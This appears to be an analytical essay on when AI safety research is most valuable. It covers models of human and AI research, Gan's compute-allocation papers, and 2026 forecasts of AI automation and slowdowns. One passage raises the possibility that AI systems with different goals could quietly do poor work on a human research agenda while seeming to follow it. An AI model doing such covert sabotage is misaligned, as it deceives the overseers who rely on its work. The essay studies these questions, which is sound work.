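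Suppose AI does 100 units of work and people raise theirs from 10 units to 11. In the additive model, the total rises from 110 to 111, or 0.9%. In the multiplicative model, it rises from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10%. Without any AI, the same extra unit would have added 10%. So AI's arrival cuts the proportional effect of human work to an eleventh in the additive model and leaves it unchanged in the multiplicative one. In an intermediate case, where progress is proportional to the square root of H × A, the extra unit adds 4.9%.

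The multiplicative model supports doing the work early only if expertise takes years to acquire and will still be relevant when the AI systems arrive. If people could learn fast enough, they could build up their understanding during crunch time instead. Gietelink Oldenziel guesses that each unit of research experience people gain today will be worth ten times as much at crunch time, but offers no measurement.

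An example shows why judgement might limit progress. Suppose AI systems propose 100 solutions to a problem, of which 10 are sound. An expert and a novice review them, and each accepts 9 of the 10 sound ones, but the expert also accepts 5% of the unsound ones and the novice accepts 30%. Two-thirds of the solutions the expert accepts are then sound, compared with a quarter of the novice's. Generating ten times as many proposals would leave those proportions unchanged, and improving them would require a better reviewer or a better way of checking.

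One commenter's experience with language models is consistent with this. The commenter finds them useful only on subjects they almost know already, because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers before a right one. The commenter suggests that competence may be a multiplier that can be negative, so someone who understands too little would do worse with AI than without it. This was in 2025, though, and the commenter couldn't tell whether better models would weaken or strengthen the effect.

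Another commenter accepts that supervision will limit progress but disagrees about what to do. A researcher who cares about some problem X could study X to become a better supervisor, or could work on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they can't fully check themselves. The commenter prefers oversight, arguing that a lack of human experts on X won't delay progress for long, whereas developers may be unable to use their strongest models because they can't do so safely. Better oversight would also help with problems other than X.

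The reply is that nobody can say whether oversight has made a model safe enough to use, because there is no scientific way to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Experts' estimates range from 0.0001% to 99%. The commenter answers that experts would disagree much less about one tested model in one planned use, and that a safety team could ask itself whether it is equally worried about two plans. That would let the team compare the plans, but it wouldn't show that either is safe. People might still need progress on the basic science most.

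### Leaving work for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research can be worth doing even if people alone have no hope of making it practical before crunch time, because AI systems could take it up later. The better people have worked out a subject, the better they can direct those systems. Without partly developed agendas to hand over, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory, and less for interpretability, which is more likely to be useful soon.

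This would change how to value an unfinished result. In the running example, suppose AI researchers would solve a problem in month 33 if they started from nothing, and in month 27 if they started from a human agenda. The agenda is then worth 0.4 of the solution's value, because it brings the solution in before B. But if the AI researchers are so fast that the agenda saves them only a day, it is worth about 0.1% of that value, even near B. (This uses the blurred dates, with a density of 0.033 a month.)

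The agenda could also affect whether the AI researchers solve the right problem. If it raises the chance of that from 50% to 60%, it is worth a tenth of the solution's value, however fast they work. This is the more durable reason to leave unfinished work behind, but it is harder to support with evidence.

A commenter under Nesov's post points out that automated researchers will pursue an agenda only if they or the people in charge of them choose it. The commenter therefore thinks people with long-term ideas should build credibility with AI companies as well as develop their ideas. The commenter would also put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier, but notes that such projects may be the most persuasive to a company.

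Another commenter thinks company leaders will matter little, because outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research. The objection is that companies own most of the computing power and may keep it for themselves once AI can automate research. They might also stop selling their strongest models if those became too useful for cyberattacks. And when progress is very fast, a model 90 days behind the frontier could be far less capable. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, so outsiders don't always have the latest ones, but this doesn't show how useful the older ones are for safety research.

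Other readers doubt the argument itself. One thinks that short timelines still cut the value of long-term research, probably by a factor of ten, because deep theory takes time away from monitoring, policy and work on current models. If the theory is wrong, it could also lead AI researchers in a bad direction. Researchers who have spent years on theory also have an obvious motive to believe that someone will finish it.

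A more basic objection is that the plan only works if people can trust the AI systems doing the research. A system with different goals could do poor work on a human agenda while appearing to follow it. The agenda would still be useful if it clearly stated what would count as a solution, since that could help people notice bad work. An agenda that only lists promising ideas would give them little protection.

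Work that takes a fixed amount of time is the clearest exception to the crunch-time argument. A reader compares AI safety with research on ageing, which often means collecting data on very slow processes. AI might analyse 20 years of records in a day, but collecting them would still take 20 years. Safety researchers studying how companies, governments or users behave over several years have the same reason to start early.

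### What is known about automated safety research

The evidence so far doesn't settle which model is right. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers AI development as a whole. At OpenAI, the pre-training team described working out ideas with Codex, and the safety-monitoring team did not. This is a slight hint that AI is contributing ideas to capability research first, but it rests on two teams' accounts of their own work.

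Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out that no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how a company divides its computing power between safety and other uses. The paper is also an example of people managing AI research. Under Gan's direction, Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft, and Gan checked the output.

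The length of crunch time is also unclear. Gan studies the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the median length of this period ranges from 9 to 18 months and the 90th percentile from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A decade would leave time for research programmes too slow to finish in nine months.

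These forecasts also don't show whether AI will automate safety research before or after capability research. One of Nesov's critics is almost certain that safety research can't outpace capability research even from an equal start. If the critic is right, automation will reduce the time left for safety research by more than it speeds that research up, and early results will become more valuable.

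### When should the learning happen?

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model. The hazard rate of catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and pace is how fast F is rising. h(F) is the danger of running such a model, which adds up month by month, and k(F) is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. Raising S by about 0.69 halves both dangers.

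The numbers come mostly from an example by the AI Futures Project and are judgements rather than estimates. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Half of the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At the 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan gets this figure by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, would cut the risk to 40%. Some other forecasts of AI catastrophe are much lower, such as a median of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

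A short pause in development reduces the total hazard by about

m × A − w

for each month it lasts, where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly danger of keeping the current model in operation. At the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

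Waiting could still be better if stronger models made safety research more productive, or if early knowledge lost value as models changed. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause during which the company moves the computing it uses for capability research to safety research. The table gives the best month to start the pause, and how many percentage points lower the risk of catastrophe is than if the company paused at once. The last two columns repeat the test for a takeoff that lasts 36 months.

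| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best start, 18-month period | Gain from waiting | Best start, 36-month period | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 0 | Month 0 | 0 |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 0 | Month 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 0.03 | Month 21.3 | 1.08 |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 3.1 | Month 26.1 | 6.2 |

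A later start can be worthwhile if safety research becomes productive enough or if early knowledge loses enough of its value. Gan concludes from the 18-month case that both must happen, but in the 36-month case the loss of value alone makes it best to wait until month 21, for a gain of only about one point. Under the general formula, enough of either could outweigh the hazard that goes unreduced in the meantime.

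Rising productivity and the loss of early knowledge both favor later research, and their effects multiply. If productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge is lost, research done halfway up the capability scale is 1.7 times as productive as research at the start, and 1.4 times as much of it survives to protect any later model. It is therefore about 2.4 times as useful to those models, but it does not reduce the hazard before that point.

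Even in the case that most favours waiting, an immediate pause cuts the risk by 44.8 points in the 18-month period, compared with 47.9 for a pause at the best date. A company that isn't sure whether knowledge will fade therefore loses little by learning early.

A legal limit on monthly risk can change the best date again. If productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard rate within a limit of 0.15 only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the hazard has passed the limit. No 12-month pause of this kind meets the stricter limit of about 0.05 that Gan uses elsewhere.

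### What the model implies for human results

Gan's company starts with no safety knowledge, but the same formulas can be used to value a result that people finish before then. Suppose the result is worth one month of the company's usual safety research, so it removes 8.3% of later hazard. On the baseline path, having it from the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72%. The table shows how much of that benefit is lost if the result comes later. In the last column, the result would lose half its value over the whole period, in step with rising capability.

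| Result arrives | Hazard still ahead | Fall in risk if the result keeps its value | Fall in risk if it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Month 12 | 89% | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Month 15 | 76% | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Month 17 | 48% | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |

A year's delay makes little difference here because Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. If AI researchers would produce the same result by month 12, people who finish it before the period begins contribute only 0.3 points, or nothing if the result fades. If AI researchers would need until month 17, the human contribution is 1.6 points for a lasting result and about 0.6 for one that fades. The crunch-time argument therefore has some force for a single result that AI can easily reproduce.

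People still couldn't leave all the research until then if the company is to stay under Gan's stricter limit. The company must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, which takes 5.8 halvings. Even with all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total, so the last six months would be enough for only about two. Every halving people achieved beforehand would save nearly three months of the company's full effort, as long as the knowledge lasted.

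Fading also makes early learning a less reliable way to keep such a limit. In one of Gan's policies, the company spends a year on safety alone and then develops its models a year late, at the usual speed. Because computing power quadruples in that year, capability research then needs only an eighth of the computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. If knowledge lasts, this policy keeps the limit as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, but that threshold rises to 1.07 if half of the knowledge is lost over the period.

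A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines when a company should spend computing power on safety if that means taking it from customers. It uses the same 18-month period and allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received. If the company gives safety a constant 14.8% of its computing power, the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it instead starts with more than a third and reduces the share in steps to 5% by the halfway point on the capability scale, the risk falls to 51.0% for the same loss of services.

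Early safety work does better in this model because the knowledge protects against more of the danger and customers lose less, since computing power is scarcer and the AI models are less useful to them. Gan shows that safety's share should fall relative to customers' share unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. If that productivity grows steadily with capability, it would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the period to reverse this at any point, and even that might not be enough.

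The main reason for caution is that the allocation model's baseline assumes automation won't make safety research more productive, even though stronger models make capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power by the end of the period. It also assumes that a given share of computing power won't produce more safety knowledge as the total grows. Someone who expects AI to transform safety research would reject both assumptions. Gan tests a threefold rise in safety research productivity, but that is just below the level at which the timing could reverse, and well short of the tenfold gain for capability research.

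## What does the calculation give for one project on 2026 forecasts?

A hypothetical safety technique would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point if it were ready before its decisive moment. Under the survival formula, finishing it six months sooner is worth one percentage point multiplied by the probability that the decisive moment falls within those six months. A planner needs a forecast to estimate that probability.

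Greenblatt's forecast under *Broad Timelines* is a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within 5. Spread evenly, that is about 0.83% a month, or 5% in six months. A six-month acceleration would then reduce risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is a 1-in-2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Ord's forecast is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, or about 0.33% a month, so the same acceleration would reduce risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

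On Greenblatt's forecast, a technique due in 30 months has a 75% chance of being in time, and one due in 24 months has an 80% chance. Finishing six months early is therefore worthwhile if rushing reduces the technique's effect by less than about 6%. On Ord's forecast, the chances are 90% and 92%, so rushing is worthwhile only if it reduces the effect by less than about 2%.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

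Greenblatt and Ord gave these figures by March, and several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from about 15% a few months before. That revision alone raises the value of six months from roughly 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points. He adds that his guesses aren't very stable when he reconsiders them.

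The AI Futures Project changed its view more sharply. One of its milestones is the *Automated Coder*, AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the project judged progress to be 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

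Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of that scenario. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and on its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is imprecise, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

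Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026), a Japanese news report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks many forecasters are catching up with evidence they should have used months ago and worries that some are now overreacting.

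The table shows the value of six months under each of these forecasts, assuming that each probability is spread evenly over its period and that the named event is the decisive moment. Kokotajlo's August figures come from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. In the last row, "likely" is taken to mean a chance of at least 50%.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability and period | Chance per month | Value of six months, in percentage points of risk |
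|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, by March | Transformative AI | 20% within 5 years | 0.33% | 0.02 |
| Greenblatt, by March | Full automation of AI research | 50% within 5 years | 0.83% | 0.05 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% from January 2029 to January 2033 | 0.73% | 0.04 |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | 1.5% | 0.09 |
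| Kokotajlo, August | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% from January to November 2028 | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence | One-third within a year | 2.8% | 0.17 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | At least 50% in 2027 | At least 4.2% | At least 0.25 |

Six months are worth at least twelve times as much in the last row as in the first, but only for a technique due during 2027. A forecaster who puts half the probability in 2027 has only half left for all later years.

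The rows differ partly because the forecasts are for different events. Sarma and colleagues note that in the survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines better than people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that rewording the same definition can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

A planner can't convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of another by adding the gap between their medians. Greenblatt's median for AI that dominates top experts is about 3.5 years later than his median for AI that contributes more to AI research than people do. But if the earlier milestone arrives before 2035, he expects the later one to follow in only about 1.75 years. The gap between the medians is longer because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up and push the later median back. He also expects faster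 progress after the earlier milestone if it comes soon.

### Why a median is not enough

Many published forecasts give only a median. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for the almost complete automation of AI research. Its model makes deliberately conservative assumptions and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence in early September was February 2033.

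Suppose two forecasters both put the median six years away, and the technique is due in month 30. One assumes a constant hazard rate, which makes finishing six months sooner worth about 0.045 percentage points. The other is sure the event will come between four and eight years from now, with every month equally likely. On that forecast, finishing six months sooner is worth nothing, because the technique will be ready in time either way.

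The calculation therefore needs at least two points on the forecast, one on each side of the finishing date. Halstead's overall forecast puts the chance of an Automated Coder arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That is a rise of 20 percentage points over five years, or about 0.33 percentage points a month, the same as Ord's rate. Halstead's model had given 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both figures because he thought they were too confident. Lowering them hardly changes the premium between 2030 and 2035, because the difference between the two figures is almost the same.

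The premium can also change abruptly near the median. One component of Kokotajlo's August model gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 10% chance by April 2027, 50% by November 2028 and 90% by September 2036. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, it comes to 2.1 percentage points a month before the median and 0.4 after it. The even spread exaggerates the drop, but a result due in early 2028 would still have a much higher premium than one due in 2032.

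Median forecasts can depend on inputs that nobody can measure well. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April forecast, Lifland puts two of his own estimates into Kokotajlo's model. Raising the current doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 4 months to 4.5 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo assumes that an Automated Coder must handle tasks that would take a person a year, with 80% reliability. Lifland's figure is 125 years, and using that as well moves the date to December 2029. Together, the two changes move the forecast three times as far as the acceleration in the example.

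### Changing one input at a time

The next table gives values for two versions of the technique. One is due at the end of 2027 but could be finished in mid-2027, and the other is due in mid-2029 but could be finished at the end of 2028.

The base case uses Greenblatt's 50% chance of full automation within five years, counting from January 2027. For illustration, it spreads the other 50% evenly over the following 20 years. It also assumes immediate use, equal leverage and no rival work. Counting from January ignores the months since March. If full automation hasn't happened by January, accounting for those months would raise 0.05 to about 0.054.

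The November forecast in the table gives 2027 a 50% probability, which is a cautious reading of Lifland and colleagues. Each later year gets half of the probability still remaining, an assumption made for illustration. All values are in percentage points of risk.

| What changes | Due at the end of 2027 | Due in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forecast: Ord's | 0.02 | 0.02 |
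| Forecast: November | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Finishing date: five years later | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adoption: one year before anyone uses the technique | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adoption: three years before anyone uses it | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Leverage: three times as high in early scenarios | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Leverage: a fifth as high in early scenarios | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rival work: others would finish a year after the team's original date, but AI doubles their speed | 0.05 | 0 |

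For the technique due in 2027, the choice of forecast affects the answer more than any other input, with results ranging from 0.02 to 0.25. The same forecasts give a range of only 0.02 to 0.06 for the technique due in 2029, so leverage matters more there than the choice of forecast.

The high leverage row corresponds to the estimate, from the 2015 figures, that work achieves almost three times as much in early scenarios even when success there is unlikely. The low leverage row is for someone who thinks early scenarios are nearly hopeless but no more neglected than later ones. On the November forecast, low leverage would cut the value for the 2027 technique from 0.25 back to 0.05. So someone who is confident that AI will soon automate research, but doubts that the technique would help much if it does, may value the six months no more than Greenblatt's forecast implies.

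In the base case, a one-year wait for adoption doesn't change the value of hurrying, because the decisive moment is equally likely in every month of the first five years. The wait does lower the technique's total expected value by 0.1 percentage points, because the technique comes into use a year later. Under the November forecast, the wait halves the value of hurrying for the 2027 technique, from 0.25 to 0.125, because it delays use until 2028, when the decisive moment is less likely.

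Rival work is the only input in the table that can reduce the value to zero. Without a speedup from AI, others would finish in month 24 in the first case and month 42 in the second, a year after the team's original dates. If AI doubles their speed, they finish in months 12 and 21. The team still gains the full six months in the first case, but in the second the others finish before the team even if it hurries. For the 2029 technique, hurrying starts to lose value once AI makes the others 40% faster, and has no value once they are 75% faster. These figures assume that AI doesn't also bring the decisive moment forward.

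### If developers slow down on purpose

The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, argued in September that companies should pace frontier development, and some AI companies have paused parts of their work this year. Christiano wants AI companies to stop some research on making AI more capable until it is safe to continue. A planner who expects a slowdown has to adjust these forecasts for it.

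The simplest way to model a slowdown is to delay every possible date of the decisive moment by the same number of months. The table shows the value of six months of acceleration under this model if the slowdown begins in January 2027 and the team keeps working at its usual speed.

| Forecast and due date | No slowdown | Dates move by 12 months | Dates move by 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's, due at the end of 2027 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
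| Greenblatt's, due in mid-2029 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| November, due at the end of 2027 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| November, due in mid-2029 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If nothing decisive can happen in 2027, a technique due that year will be ready in time even if its team doesn't hurry. The technique due in mid-2029 becomes more urgent under the November forecast, because the slowdown moves the most dangerous months closer to when it is due. Its team would almost certainly have been too late before, but now has a realistic chance of finishing in time.

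The slowdown also makes the technique more valuable even if the team doesn't hurry. On the November forecast, the chance that the mid-2029 version is in time rises from 19% to 38% with a 12-month slowdown and to 75% with a 24-month one. The 12-month slowdown adds about 0.19 percentage points to the technique's value, three times what finishing six months early would add without a slowdown. On Greenblatt's forecast it adds 0.1 points, twice what finishing early would add. A slowdown would also make every other safety result due around that time more valuable, whereas accelerating one project helps only that project.

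Starting the 12-month slowdown in January 2028 would help the mid-2029 technique just as much, as long as the decisive moment hadn't already come. It would do nothing for the technique due at the end of 2027.

These gains shrink if the slowdown also delays safety work. If a team loses access to the newest models for a year and finishes six months late as a result, it gains only six months on the deadline. The gains also depend on the type of slowdown. Postponing a model's public release doesn't help a method that developers must apply before training ends, and a pause in training may not change a legislature's timetable.

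Slowing AI development by as much as a year is also hard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same 18-month period as the papers on safety research. If a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 25%, the period lengthens only to 22.1 months, because computing power keeps growing. By the same formula, a 12-month delay would require cutting the share to about 8%, and a 24-month delay to less than 2%.

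Gan finds that a common rule chosen to serve the joint interests of three competing companies would stretch the period to 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

A common rule would need a measure of speed that both companies and outsiders accept. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published data on how its pre-training had improved over time and proposed that the industry use such figures for pacing.

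A planner who can't tell whether a slowdown will happen can average the results with and without one. Under the November forecast, with an even chance of a 12-month slowdown from January, six months of acceleration is worth about 0.13 percentage points for the technique due in 2027 and 0.09 for the one due in 2029. The possibility of a slowdown halves the value of accelerating the first technique and raises the value of accelerating the second by half.
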